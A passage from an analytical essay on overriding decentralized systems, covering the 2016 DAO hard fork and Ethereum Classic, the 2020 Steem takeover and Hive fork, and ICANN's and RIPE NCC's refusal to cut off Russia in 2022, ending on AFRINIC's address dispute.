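That left a hard fork, which Wilcke (2016) set out in *To fork or not to fork* on 15 July. At the start of block 1,920,000, upgraded software would empty The DAO, its reserve account and all their child DAOs, more than a hundred accounts in total, and move the ether to a refund program. Investors could then exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The curators, well-known community members whom The DAO had appointed to guard against certain attacks, would distribute the remaining ether in cases that did not fit this rate.

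The fork went ahead on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the change, calls it an "irregular state change" and notes that the protocol's rules otherwise stayed the same. (EIPs are Ethereum's counterpart to Bitcoin's BIPs.) The attacker's transactions are still in the ledger, along with every payment that other people made in the five weeks afterwards, so the fork was not the full rollback described in reports at the time, including one in Fortune (2016). A purchase made with ether on 1 July still stood, and the buyer didn't have to wait for a second confirmation as Bitcoin users had in 2010.

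Refunds began immediately. CoinDesk counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, by which time investors had taken out about 43% of the money.

### How anyone knew that users agreed

Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. The foundation did have to make the smaller decision of which chain the next version of Geth would use by default, and it settled this by a vote. The default mattered because most people who installed the new version would leave its settings alone, so the default chain would start with a large advantage.

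The vote used a website called Carbonvote, which counted each ether as one vote. Holders of about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence took part, a turnout of 5.5%. The fork received 3.96 million votes, or 87%, with 0.58 million against. One address, which opponents have emphasised, supplied about a quarter of the yes votes, but the fork would have had about 84% without it. The low turnout matters more, because holders of another 3.4 million ether, about 4% of the supply, could have reversed the result by voting no. Genesis complains that the foundation gave only 12 hours' notice, while half the world was asleep. The objectors' declaration of independence adds that the foundation had earlier called the vote unofficial, which suggests that voting was already under way and that people learned only at the last minute that it would count.

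Buterin later criticized coin votes in *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), writing that low turnout makes a vote seem less legitimate and easier for someone with a small share of the coins to sway. He also described such votes as flags that help people coordinate. The Carbonvote could do that despite being a poor sample of opinion, because Geth's developers had promised to act on the result. A no result would have left the old chain as the default, which might well have stopped the fork.

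Mining pools also held votes. At Ethermine, miners with 75% of the participating computing power voted in favour. At its sister pool Ethpool, miners with 65% voted against. That result may not have been genuine, because one owner of mining machines said that a customer had rented them on the last day for about 50% more than mining would have earned, apparently to influence the vote. The operators supported the fork despite the vote against it. They explained that every other large pool was going to, and that they wouldn't risk their miners' income on a chain that was likely to be abandoned.

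Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners were on the new chain. A single pool could not have changed much by refusing. If most pools had refused together, the new chain would have been slow and easier to attack, and exchanges might have hesitated to trade its coins. Even then, miners could not have forced users back to the old chain the way they had in 2013, because upgraded nodes would have rejected it however long it grew.

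The exchanges had more influence over what happened afterwards. As long as none of them traded the old chain's coin, miners had little reason to produce it. According to Genesis, Poloniex, a large exchange, listed it three days after the fork and mentioned "repeated assurances" from the foundation's representatives that hardly anyone was interested in the old chain. That listing probably saved the old chain, and other exchanges soon followed.

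On 26 July Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the foundation's resources to the new chain, citing the Carbonvote and the fact that applications and other services had moved there. The new chain kept the name Ethereum. By then the vote, the default, the largest pools and the foundation all favored the new chain, but they weren't independent, because the vote had set the default, the foundation cited the vote, and Ethpool's operators followed the other pools.

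### Was it right to take the money back?

The supporters of the fork had a strong case. The DAO's own records showed how many tokens each address held, so nobody had to judge individual claims for a refund. The investors were also among the earliest and most enthusiastic users of a new technology. Ethereum was less than a year old, and The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes the worry that an attack this large could derail the whole project. On the day of the theft, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about ten million dollars into most programs until they had better ways to deal with bugs. Supporters could see The DAO as an early mistake that the community could correct once, while the community was still small enough.

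Vice published a more general argument. A judge can refuse to apply the wording of a law if the result would defeat the law's purpose. A computer program can't do that, so the people who run it have to. Because they can agree to change the ledger, leaving a theft in place is also a decision, and they should answer for it. Reijers and colleagues also say this decision is made outside the code, but the Vice article describes it as a duty of the whole community.

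Some supporters also feared that the thief's ether would threaten Ethereum's planned change from miners to validators, because validators' influence depends on how much they deposit. This argument was weaker, since the attacker had about 4.5% of all ether, far too little to control the network, and Genesis says the designers of the new system rejected the worry.

Opponents pointed out that the investors had accepted the risk in writing. The DAO's terms stated that its code "controls and sets forth all terms", overriding anything its promoters said in plain English. Ethereum had also advertised itself as a platform for applications that nobody could stop or interfere with. People who had bought ether because of that promise, but had never invested in The DAO, would share the consequences of breaking it. Only The DAO's investors would get anything back, so opponents called the fork a bailout.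 They also asked what would stop the next group of victims, or a government, from demanding the same.

Insiders also had money at stake. A former head of communications at the foundation had co-founded Slock.it. According to Genesis, all of the curators had worked for the foundation or the Ethereum project. DuPont counts Buterin among the curators. Fortune reported a complaint that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO. These were conflicts of interest, and the foundation should have been more open about them, but they don't prove capture. Genesis concedes that nobody can tell how much such interests influenced the decision. The refund also went to at least 10,000 people on equal terms, a much wider group than capture usually benefits.

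In a letter that circulated under the attacker's name, the writer claimed to have "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the code, and argued that The DAO's terms made this legal. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker wrote the letter. DuPont points out that the law normally considers people's intentions and wouldn't let a set of terms override common sense.

The letter also fails by its own logic. If whatever the code allows is fair, then the fork was fair too, because nothing in the protocol prevented the owners of Ethereum's nodes from changing their software. They had never promised the attacker that they would keep running the same software, and The DAO's terms could bind, at most, the people who dealt with The DAO. Holders of ether who had never invested in The DAO had a better complaint than the attacker, because they had relied on what the foundation advertised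 and had broken no one's trust.

### The chain that kept the theft

The objectors named the old chain Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence, which Ethereum Classic still publishes, states that "code is law" and that nobody may reverse or modify transactions for any reason. It permits changes to the protocol only to fix or upgrade the technology. This exception allows more change than "code is law" suggests. In December 2017 the community used a hard fork to cap the supply of its coin at 210.7 million, which changed everyone's expectations about the currency but left balances unchanged.

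After the split, owners of ether had coins on both chains, and a payment signed on one was usually valid on the other. If you paid someone in the new ether, the recipient could copy the transaction to the old chain and collect your old ether as well. The foundation had not built in any protection against this. Genesis suggests that the omission may have been deliberate, since preparing for a split would have made people expect one. That may be right, and it would have made sense given the coordination game, but some exchanges and users lost coins as a result. Ethereum Classic did not fix the problem on its side until January 2017.

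The fork still left the attacker with about 3.5 million coins on the old chain, Ethereum Classic, after the volunteers stopped contesting the child DAO there. In September 2016 Fortune put the value of all Ethereum Classic at 119 million dollars, which would make the attacker's share worth roughly 5 million, compared with 53 million at the time of the theft. By this estimate, the override took back about nine tenths of the stolen value. The volunteers also held the old-chain copy of the money they had rescued, and they tried to sell part of it through exchanges without consulting the investors who owned it. Poloniex froze most of what it received. The investors eventually got their coins on Ethereum Classic too, through a refund program.

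Ethereum Classic's coin rose from a low of about 0.01 ether to a peak of 0.4 about a week later, but it was never worth more than ether. The chain also had far fewer miners, which made it easier to attack. In January 2019 someone gathered more than half of its computing power and spent about 1.1 million dollars' worth of coins twice. In August 2020 attackers used the same method to take more than 7 million dollars from exchanges. The community kept going. When Ethereum was about to abandon mining in 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that the price of Ethereum Classic had tripled, and that Buterin recommended it to anyone who preferred the old method as "a totally fine chain". It is now the largest blockchain of its kind that still uses miners, though it had only 515 nodes in November 2026. On the chain's tenth anniversary, its supporters were still complaining about the Carbonvote (Ethereum Classic,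 2025).

### Why nobody has managed it since

The opponents of the fork had predicted that it would be the first of many, and the next serious test came in November 2017. Parity Technologies, a company led by one of Ethereum's co-founders, had written wallet software in which hundreds of wallets depended on one shared piece of code. A user gained control of that code, apparently by accident, and deleted it. Nobody stole anything, but the owners could no longer move about 514,000 ether, worth around 150 million dollars.

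In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed EIP-999, a hard fork that would restore a corrected version of the deleted code. In some ways this was an easier case than The DAO, because there was no thief to take the money from, no deadline, and no dispute over who owned the coins. But a coin vote went against the proposal by about 55% to 39%, and Ethereum's developers never scheduled it, so the ether is still stuck.

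The frozen coins amounted to about half a percent of the supply, compared with 14% in The DAO in 2016, so far fewer people had a personal stake in the rescue. Much of the money belonged to a project connected to Parity, whose code had failed, and other users did not see why they should take a risk to repair a company's mistake. Users also knew by then that a split could last. In July 2016 they had heard that the old chain would die out, and could reasonably expect everyone to end up on the new one, but by 2018 the old chain, Ethereum Classic, had been trading for nearly two years. Supporters of EIP-999 therefore had to want the repair enough to risk creating a third chain.

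A Twitter poll by Buterin about three years after the DAO fork suggests how far opinion had moved against intervention. He asked how much ether would have to be at stake before people would support one. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said intervention was never acceptable, according to The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*. The Defiant sensibly questioned whether they would say the same with their own money at risk. Buterin's Twitter followers aren't a representative sample either, but the result was public, and anyone planning another fork would have seen it.

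The largest test was the theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Hackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, tricked the exchange's staff into approving a transaction that handed over control of a wallet. They took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly 1.5 billion dollars. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, asked Buterin whether he would support rolling back the chain. Hayes argued that the community had already given up on an unchangeable ledger with the DAO fork in 2016, so it might as well do so again.

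Ethereum's developers rejected the idea, and the practical obstacles were much greater than in 2016. The DAO's money had sat in known accounts for a month, so the fork could move it without affecting anyone else. Bybit's hackers began spreading the ether across many addresses and exchanging it for other currencies almost at once, so moving it back would soon have meant taking it from people who had bought it in good faith. A true rollback would have been worse, because it would have cancelled every transaction since the theft. Suppose a customer had sold ether on an exchange that afternoon and withdrawn dollars. The rollback would have returned her ether but could not have made her bank return the dollars, so the exchange would have lost both. In 2025 a few hours on Ethereum included an enormous number of such trades, many of them connected to other blockchains that would not have rolled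 back.

Bybit also needed a rescue less than The DAO's investors did. Within a few days it had borrowed and bought enough ether to cover the loss, and it kept paying its customers throughout, so no large group of victims depended on a fork to get their money back.

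## Steem: a purchased majority and the community that left, 2020

Coin votes were binding on Steem, a blockchain for blogging that started in March 2016, whereas Ethereum's votes on The DAO and on Parity's frozen ether only advised the people who ran the software. Holders of Steem's coin, STEEM, elected the producers who ran the chain, and the software put the winners in charge automatically. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company behind Steem. Less than three weeks later, producers on Sun's side held every elected seat.

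### How 51% of the votes wins every seat

Steem's main website, Steemit, resembled Reddit, except that authors of popular posts earned coins. On the underlying blockchain, 21 block producers, called witnesses, took turns adding a block every three seconds. Voters elected 20 of them, and the last seat rotated among the runners-up. The witnesses also set the rules, and 17 of them had to approve any change.

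To vote, holders had to lock up, or stake, their coins, which they could then withdraw only in 13 weekly instalments. A holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, each of whom received the full weight of the holder's stake. Holders could also let another account, called a proxy, vote for them.

Suppose holders have staked 100 million coins, and one bloc controls 51 million of them. The bloc approves 20 candidates, giving each 51 million votes. Even if everyone else unites behind a rival list, no candidate on it can get more than 49 million, so the bloc's candidates take all 20 seats.

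The result would be different if each coin counted only once. The bloc could put 5.1 million votes behind each of ten candidates, and its opponents could put 4.9 million behind each of ten others. To win an eleventh seat, the bloc would need more than 4.9 million votes for each of 11 candidates, or over 53.9 million in all, which it doesn't have. Each side would get ten seats, and neither could change the rules alone.

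In practice, an attacker needs much less than half of all coins, because many holders don't vote and the rest don't vote together. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues found in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that more than half of Steem's voters consistently approved fewer than three candidates. An attacker who wants 17 seats has to beat only the fourth-strongest defender, because the top three can keep their seats but can't block anything.

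Li and colleagues calculated that if each voter could approve only four candidates, an attacker would need 4.25 times the defenders' stake to take over Steem. Under the 30-vote rule, matching their stake is enough. With a limit of four, united defenders could put their full stake behind four candidates, enough to block any change. The attacker would have to match that stake for each of 17 candidates, but each coin could back only four of them, so the attacker would need 17/4 times as much stake. A limit below four adds nothing, because it weakens both sides equally. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, likewise found that allowing fewer votes per account makes a takeover more expensive only up to a point, so a one-vote limit may be unnecessary.

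### A promise outside the code

Steemit Inc. had mined many coins at the start, before most people could take part. These coins, which users called the "ninja-mined stake", made up about 20% of the supply. The company had promised for years to use them to develop Steem and attract users, and never to vote with them. Its co-founder Ned Scott had included this promise in a 2017 roadmap, but nothing in the protocol enforced it.

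On 14 February 2020 Steemit and TRON announced a partnership, and Scott said he had sold the company to Sun. CoinDesk reported in *Steemit Sets Up Shop on Tron Network* that the plan was to eventually replace STEEM with a TRON-based coin. That would have ended Steem as a separate blockchain, and Sun now owned enough coins to elect producers who would agree to it.

The sitting producers acted first. At 22:00 UTC on 23 February, according to the *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020), a majority of them adopted a soft fork that froze five accounts belonging to Steemit. They had prepared it in private. The accounts could no longer vote, or sell, transfer or withdraw coins. In the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, the producers called the freeze temporary and reversible, and said they were turning a good-faith agreement into one the code enforced.

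The producers had some authority to do this, since voters had elected them and all but one or two of the top 20 took part. But they hadn't asked voters about the freeze. They told anyone who objected to vote for other producers, but Sun could not vote with his frozen accounts.

Some users objected in the comments that nobody would invest in a chain where 20 people could take away an investor's coins. Others asked when the temporary measure would end. One user called on all 20 producers to resign, since otherwise they would seem to be protecting their own pay. A producer named netuoso replied that the pay was below minimum wage and mocked the user for owning only about $13 in staked coins.

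One producer, who wrote *Statement*, had run a narrower version that stopped Sun's accounts from voting but let them withdraw and transfer coins. If that proved too weak, the producer thought, the community should start a separate chain without TRON. Supporters of the full freeze replied that Sun could withdraw coins and stake them again from a new account, and that a single weekly instalment might make that account one of the five largest on Steem. They had a point, and another producer noted in *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta* that the promise had also covered how the company would spend the coins. But the 13-week withdrawal schedule would have left time to negotiate, and a ban on voting alone would have been much harder to portray as theft.

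### Forty-four minutes

Sun's first reply was friendly. In an *Open Letter To Steem Community* (2020), Sun invited the top 50 producers to a meeting planned for 6 March. The takeover came on 2 March.

Li and colleagues reconstructed the takeover from the blockchain's records. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked about 7.5 million dollars' worth of coins. They and six other accounts gave their votes to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy approved 20 candidates who had previously had almost no support, and each of the community's leading producers dropped exactly 20 places. The new producers spent the last nine minutes installing software that lifted the freeze. Sun then immediately used his purchased coins to vote for them too.

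Those coins were frozen, so Sun's first votes came from three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, the last of which he partly owned. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that together they staked more than 42 million STEEM. Much of this belonged to their customers. A customer with 10,000 STEEM at Binance might find that the exchange had locked up her coins and used them to vote out the producers she supported.

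Vitalik Buterin called this a "de facto bribe attack" on coin voting, in which exchanges offer holders convenience and take their votes in return, though most customers did not know they were giving up a vote. Steem's rules gave the vote to whoever controlled the coins, and exchanges control the coins their customers deposit.

Every step of the takeover followed Steem's rules as written, so strictly speaking it was not an override. The freeze, however, had departed from those rules. The old producers lost their seats and their pay, but they had no right to keep either after losing an election. The exchanges' customers had a better complaint. Nobody had asked them, and they faced a 13-week wait for their coins, which Steemit had to propose an emergency hard fork to shorten.

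### Sun's case and the exchanges' retreat

Sun had bought the company openly, and a representative told the community that the contract did not restrict how he used the coins. The producers had frozen the coins without talking to Sun first, relying on promises he had not made. Steemit's *An Open Letter to the Community* (2020) presented the takeover as correcting a small group's hostile behaviour, and promised that Steem would not merge into TRON without the community's agreement. Steemit's best argument, which ForkLog quotes at length, was that the same group could freeze any community member's coins on any terms it liked.

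That argument was right about the producers' power. But a company's promises don't normally disappear when somebody buys it, and these had been public for years, though no court had settled whether a roadmap was legally binding. Sun also undermined his defense of property rights by voting with other people's coins.

Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, admitted approving the votes but said he "thought it was a regular upgrade/hard fork". Huobi said TRON had told it that Steem was at immediate risk of attack, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). If so, Huobi had acted on an interested party's account of an emergency without checking it. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months.

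Users had known that the exchanges and Steemit held enough coins to take over the chain. Li and colleagues think users treated the danger as theoretical because they considered these holders neutral. Zhao still described Binance as neutral after the takeover. He may well have meant it, but an exchange that votes with its customers' coins on request gives an advantage to the first party that asks.

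### The defenders fight back, then leave

On the day of the takeover, a well-known user published a list of candidates and urged everyone to support them. Within a day, Steem recorded nearly 40,000 vote and proxy changes, about a hundred times the usual number. CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* describes coin holders organising on a chat server that one of the producers ran. The list brought scattered votes together. By the second day, the voters who followed it had more than ten times the voting power of those who resisted on their own. Ten days after the takeover, all the listed candidates were in the top 25.

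By 8 March each side held ten of the elected seats. Changing the rules required 17 approvals, so the community could block any change by Sun's side but was seven seats short of restoring the freeze. Both sides kept buying coins to gain votes, and Sun had more money. In mid-March Sun's side pulled ahead again.

On 20 March the community launched Hive, a hard fork that copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances but gave no coins to the accounts holding Sun's purchased stake or to some users who had supported his producers. Hive withheld about 83.2 million coins in all, according to Cryptonewz's *Steem hard fork confiscates 63m community immediately takes it back* (2020).

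A group of developers and former producers wrote Hive without holding a binding vote, and each user then decided whether to take part. Exchanges mattered again, this time by supporting the fork. The Block's *Binance, Huobi to support Steem hard fork into Hive* reported that Binance would give customers one new coin for each STEEM they held, and that Huobi planned something similar.

Steemit called the exclusions a violation of property rights. Hive's defenders replied that the founders of a new chain could give its coins to anyone they liked, and that Sun still had all his coins on Steem. This is a fair answer for Sun's stake, because the exclusion enforced a promise about those coins. It is less convincing for the ordinary users, many of them Korean, who were excluded because they had voted for Sun's producers. They had broken no promise, yet they were denied the copy of their balance that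 nearly everyone else received on the new chain. The community had left Steem over an unfair election, and it was wrong to start the new chain by punishing people for their votes.

### The other side seizes coins

In early April, Steemit announced in *Restoring Community Governance* that it had removed all its temporary producers and would try to stay neutral. But voting records show that the company's main account kept supporting active producers until about August 2020, five months after the takeover.

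The new producers soon froze several opponents' accounts. They justified this in another *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, where one commenter pointed out that an appeal would depend on a vote that Steemit's own proxy seemed able to decide. On 20 May the producers used a hard fork to confiscate 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $5 million, from dissenting users, whom they accused of sending spam transactions, among other things. NewsBTC's *Justin Sun responds over Steemit hardfork vows to get crypto funds back* reported a complaint by the programmer Andrew Chaney that nobody outside could review the code beforehand.

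Sun denied any part in the decision and pointed out that Hive had taken coins first. But Hive had withheld copies and left the originals alone, whereas the producers on Steem took the only STEEM these people had, including some they had bought. Unlike the February freeze, which was meant to be reversible and relied on a public promise about the coins, the May seizure was permanent and relied on accusations that the accusers judged themselves. An unknown participant diverted the coins to the exchange Bittrex and asked it to return them to their owners. Bittrex held on to them, and in June several of the owners sued.

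Even so, the seizure relied on a power that the community's own producers had demonstrated three months earlier, when they imposed the first freeze. Buterin said that a chain is "its maintainers' responsibility, not their property", according to Cryptonewz's *Steem Drama Heats Up as Tron’s Justin Sun Threatens Vitalik Buterin*. He was criticizing Sun, but the comment applies just as well to those producers.

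### How power and people divided

Li and colleagues measured concentration by crediting each producer's blocks to the voters who had elected it, in proportion to their stakes. Before the takeover, it took 49 voters to account for half of all blocks, and on 2 March it took two. The number recovered to about 14 while the two sides competed for seats. When the chains split, it fell to 5 on Steem and rose to 29 on Hive. A year later, Hive's number was still well above Steem's, but below Steem's level before Sun arrived.

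These numbers count accounts, so they overstate how many people were deciding independently. Among the 100 largest voters, the same study found six groups of accounts that had changed their votes in unison at least ten times. Hive's advantage was also smaller on the study's other measure, how evenly power was spread among the top 100 voters, with the two chains about level after five months. Both measures show that the takeover itself concentrated power sharply.

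All 27 producers who had dominated block production on Steem were gone from it within two months, and 25 of them carried on at Hive. Only one of the 20 who replaced them on Steem had ever produced a block before. The continuity helped Hive start smoothly, but it also meant that the people accused of protecting their seats in February had kept them. Some app developers had already left Steem. The makers of SteemWallet withdrew it from Apple's App Store, and Steem Engine took its website down in protest.

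Ordinary users divided less clearly. Ba (2023) counted activity on both chains from the split until January 2021. Hive had about 206 million social actions, such as comments and votes on posts, or roughly 72% of the total across both chains. Steem had 79 million. But Steem also had roughly 72% of financial operations, such as transfers, with 10.3 million to Hive's 4 million. These figures count actions rather than users, so a few busy accounts or automated programs can inflate them, and people could use both chains.

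Users' relationships help explain who moved. *The role of groups in a user migration* (Ba, Zignani and Gaito, 2022) found that groups on the margins of the network were more likely to leave, while users in tightly connected groups that paid one another were more likely to stay. *Analyzing user migration in blockchain online social networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2025) found that when such trading groups did intend to leave, they showed an interest in posts about the migration. Moving is harder for a trader than for someone whose friends are all moving, because a trader also needs customers and a market on the new platform.

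Within weeks, the coins of Hive, the blockchain started by the people who left, were worth about 234 million dollars in total, roughly three times as much as Steem's.

### What leaving could and couldn't do

Leaving worked for Hive's founders because Sun's power came from his coins, and the founders could create a new ledger that left those coins out. Ethereum Classic couldn't exclude the miners who attacked it in this way, because a miner's machines work on any chain that uses the same puzzle. Hive's founders had also spent more than two weeks organising voters against Sun, so they knew who was likely to join them. Support from exchanges made the new coin easy to trade.

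A community that can defend its seats may not need to leave. In December 2021, the company that launched EOSIO, a blockchain with a similar voting system, planned to transfer about 6% of the coin supply to another firm. EOSIO's producers stopped the company from using those coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this outcome to EOSIO's stronger resistance to takeovers, though a 6% stake was also much less of a threat than a 20% stake.

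Hive kept the rule of 30 approvals, so a majority bloc could still win every seat. It did add a 30-day wait before newly staked coins can be used to vote on governance, as *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* explains. On Steem, this delay would have exposed the exchanges' plan long before their votes counted, and the exchanges gave up within days once their customers complained. The delay would not stop a patient buyer, or someone who, like Sun, bought coins that were already staked.

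Hive's users also had to leave a lot behind. Sun kept the Steem name, the company and the steemit.com website, where the operators soon hid posts about Hive. Copying accounts to Hive did not bring over the customers and trading partners who stayed on Steem. Users could take their old posts and a copy of their balance, but the original coins remained on Steem, and anyone who had staked them needed 13 weeks to withdraw them all. The May seizure came less than nine weeks after Hive's launch, before anyone who started withdrawing at the launch could have finished.

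By then, the voters who had once held half of Steem's elected seats could no longer block it, because their voting power on Steem had fallen as they moved to Hive. As more of them left, it became easier for the new producers to take the coins of those who had not finished leaving.

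## Internet names and addresses: the refusal to cut off Russia and the paralysis of AFRINIC

The internet's master list of names is a small public file, easier to copy than the ledger that Hive's founders copied from Steem. But hardly anyone stops using it, because a name is useful only if it takes everybody to the same place. The organisations that look after the internet's names and addresses are ordinary legal bodies with staff and bylaws, and they are subject to the courts. In 2022 two of them refused to cut off Russia. A third, AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa, tried in 2021 to take addresses back from one of its members, and in the fight that followed it lost its board, its chief executive and control of its own affairs.

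### One file that everyone copies

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. Suppose you visit example.ru. Your internet provider's software queries a root server to find the machines responsible for names ending in .ru, then queries one of those machines for the address of example.ru. The root servers answer from a single file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .ru or .com) and the machines responsible for it.

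ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit in California that decides which changes go into the file. For a country's domain, it mostly checks requests that come from within that country, as Olive (2022) explained to ICANN's community in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*. The American company Verisign then makes the edit and distributes the new file to the root servers. Twelve independent organisations run these 13 servers, each of which is really many machines in different countries that share one address.

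Internet providers use these servers voluntarily. Their software comes with the servers' addresses already filled in, and an engineer could replace them in a few minutes. But a provider that switched to a different root might send its customers to different sites from the ones everyone else reaches under the same names, or to no site at all. Every provider expects nearly all the others to stay with ICANN's root, so even a provider that dislikes ICANN stays. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, calls the root "a unique technical chokepoint" and sees no equivalent in AI models.

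Until 2016 the US government could block any change to the internet's root zone. ICANN managed the zone under a contract with the Department of Commerce, which reviewed each edit before Verisign made it. Some American politicians wanted to keep that control. CircleID's *Senate Letter to ICANN Board Showcases Critical Misunderstanding* (2016) describes a letter that used ICANN's dealings with China to question whether it was fit to work without American supervision. The contract ended anyway on 1 October 2016, and since then no government has had to approve an edit. The companies, technical groups, governments and users in ICANN's community can together reject its budget or remove its board. As a Californian non-profit, ICANN still has to obey American law.

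Separate organizations, the five regional registries, hand out blocks of numerical addresses to internet providers and other networks, and record who holds each block. RIPE NCC, in Amsterdam, covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. AFRINIC, in Mauritius, covers Africa and the Indian Ocean. The registries carry no traffic. Network operators consult the registries' records when deciding which routes to trust, but could ignore them.

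### What Ukraine asked for, and what was possible

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, ICANN received a letter from Ukraine's deputy prime minister. Fedorov (2022) asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic counterpart .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, to help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them, and to shut down four root server machines in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation repeated these requests in a separate letter to RIPE NCC, and also asked it to withdraw the right to use internet addresses from all of its Russian members.

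Fedorov argued that propaganda websites had made Russia's atrocities possible, and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were stopping citizens and the government from communicating. He thought that without the Russian domains, users would look for reliable information elsewhere. He also presented the measures as part of the sanctions that governments around the world already supported.

*Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of engineers, internet officials and politicians, gives the best account of what these measures would have done. ICANN's position mattered most for the domains. If it had told Verisign to delete .ru, and the root server operators had accepted the new root zone file, names ending in .ru would have stopped working for most of the world within about two days, as providers' stored copies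 expired. Nearly all the people affected would have been Russian-speaking civilians. The Russian military probably didn't depend on foreign servers to look up names. Russia would also have set up its own root at once, and other countries might have followed, which would have split the internet's naming system much as a hard fork splits a blockchain.

The other measures would have achieved less. ICANN does not issue security certificates, but hundreds of other organisations do, some of them controlled by governments. If Russian certificates had been revoked, the state could easily have replaced its own, but customers of Russian banks would have been exposed to fraud until the banks replaced theirs. The four root server machines that Fedorov wanted shut down all shared the address of the root server that ICANN runs, so ICANN could probably have had them switched off. But they held only copies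 of a public file, and Russian providers would have used other copies.

RIPE NCC's members could have adopted a policy that removed Russian networks from the registry, but a network can keep using an address after losing its registration. If RIPE NCC then gave the address to someone else, two networks would be trying to use it. Altering the signed records that large networks use to check automatically who may use which addresses would have been more effective. It would have cut off chosen Russian networks quickly and been just as quick to undo. Groothuis and colleagues still rejected it, because network operators who saw security records used for sanctions might stop relying on them, which would make everyone easier to attack.

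### Why ICANN and RIPE NCC refused

Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, replied on 2 March that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative (letter reproduced in *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia*, 2022). He added that acting on one country's request about another country's domain would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC (2022) refused eight days later, citing its lack of a mandate, the policies its community had adopted and Dutch law. It also pointed out that operators use the registry to find out where traffic comes from, including traffic they want to block, and that deleting the Russian entries would have made this harder.

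A civil society letter to President Biden, published by Access Now (2022), warned that interfering with Russians' internet access would hurt people who were organising against the war or trying to report on it honestly. CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) supported economic sanctions but called Ukraine's proposal "misguided and dangerous" because it threatened the neutral administration of names and numbers.

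Marby's letter did not clearly distinguish the actions ICANN was unable to take from those it was unwilling to take. ICANN couldn't revoke certificates, but it could have started the deletion of .ru, and only its own policies and the likely reaction prevented it. His statement that nobody can shut down the internet was true, but it understated how much harm that one edit could cause.

The refusal was still right, because the measure would have missed the army and hit civilians.

 

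The risk of setting a precedent was also a good reason to refuse. If ICANN had acted for Ukraine, every government with a grievance could have asked for the same, and governments that feared being next would have had a reason to build their own DNS roots. If the invasion had come before October 2016, Ukraine could have taken its request to the US government, and a refusal would have looked like American policy.

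Neutrality is a weaker reason than either of these, because leaving Russia connected was also a decision, as Vice had argued about leaving the DAO theft in place. RIPE NCC was also not strictly neutral. In the same letter, it promised that Ukrainian members would keep their addresses even if they couldn't pay their bills or complete some of their paperwork. Hardly anyone could object to this exception, because it protected some members and took nothing from the others.

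Groothuis and colleagues agreed that cutting off a whole population was wrong, but thought the internet's institutions could not dismiss the question. Their signatories included a sitting ICANN director and ICANN's founding president. They proposed a small new body to decide, by consensus and after due process, whether to list particular addresses and domains of the Russian military and its propaganda agencies. It would publish the list in the formats networks already use to block spam and malware, and each network would choose whether to apply it. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, expected the list to be empty 99% of the time.

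This would have avoided the worst problems with Ukraine's request, because the new body could only have coordinated willing networks, and ICANN and RIPE NCC would have stayed out of it. But spam lists work because almost everybody agrees about spam, and there was no such agreement here. In *Censorship*, Knodel (2022) told Woodcock that the discussion itself showed a lack of consensus, and that the group had ignored warnings about the effects on more important political negotiations.

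### A dispute over six million addresses

IPv4 addresses, the internet's older type, are scarce, and networks that can't get enough from a registry have to lease or buy them. Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC issued 6,291,456 of these addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. In 2021, AFRINIC accused the company of breaching its service agreement and moved to take the addresses back.

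Much of the argument is about whether addresses meant for Africa may serve customers elsewhere. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports measurements from 2026 that link Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses found in use outside the continent. These measurements don't settle whether the company broke its contract, because that depends on what the agreement and AFRINIC's policies required.

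AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists about 95 legal matters between June 2020 and June 2026. Cloud Innovation started 26 of them in 2021 alone, counting appeals, and it lost or withdrew most of those. But it could keep its addresses without winning, because a temporary order it obtained in March 2021 protected them. A judge ruled for AFRINIC on 7 July, and Cloud Innovation appealed. On 15 July AFRINIC promised to follow the temporary order until the court had heard the appeal, so it still couldn't take back any addresses.

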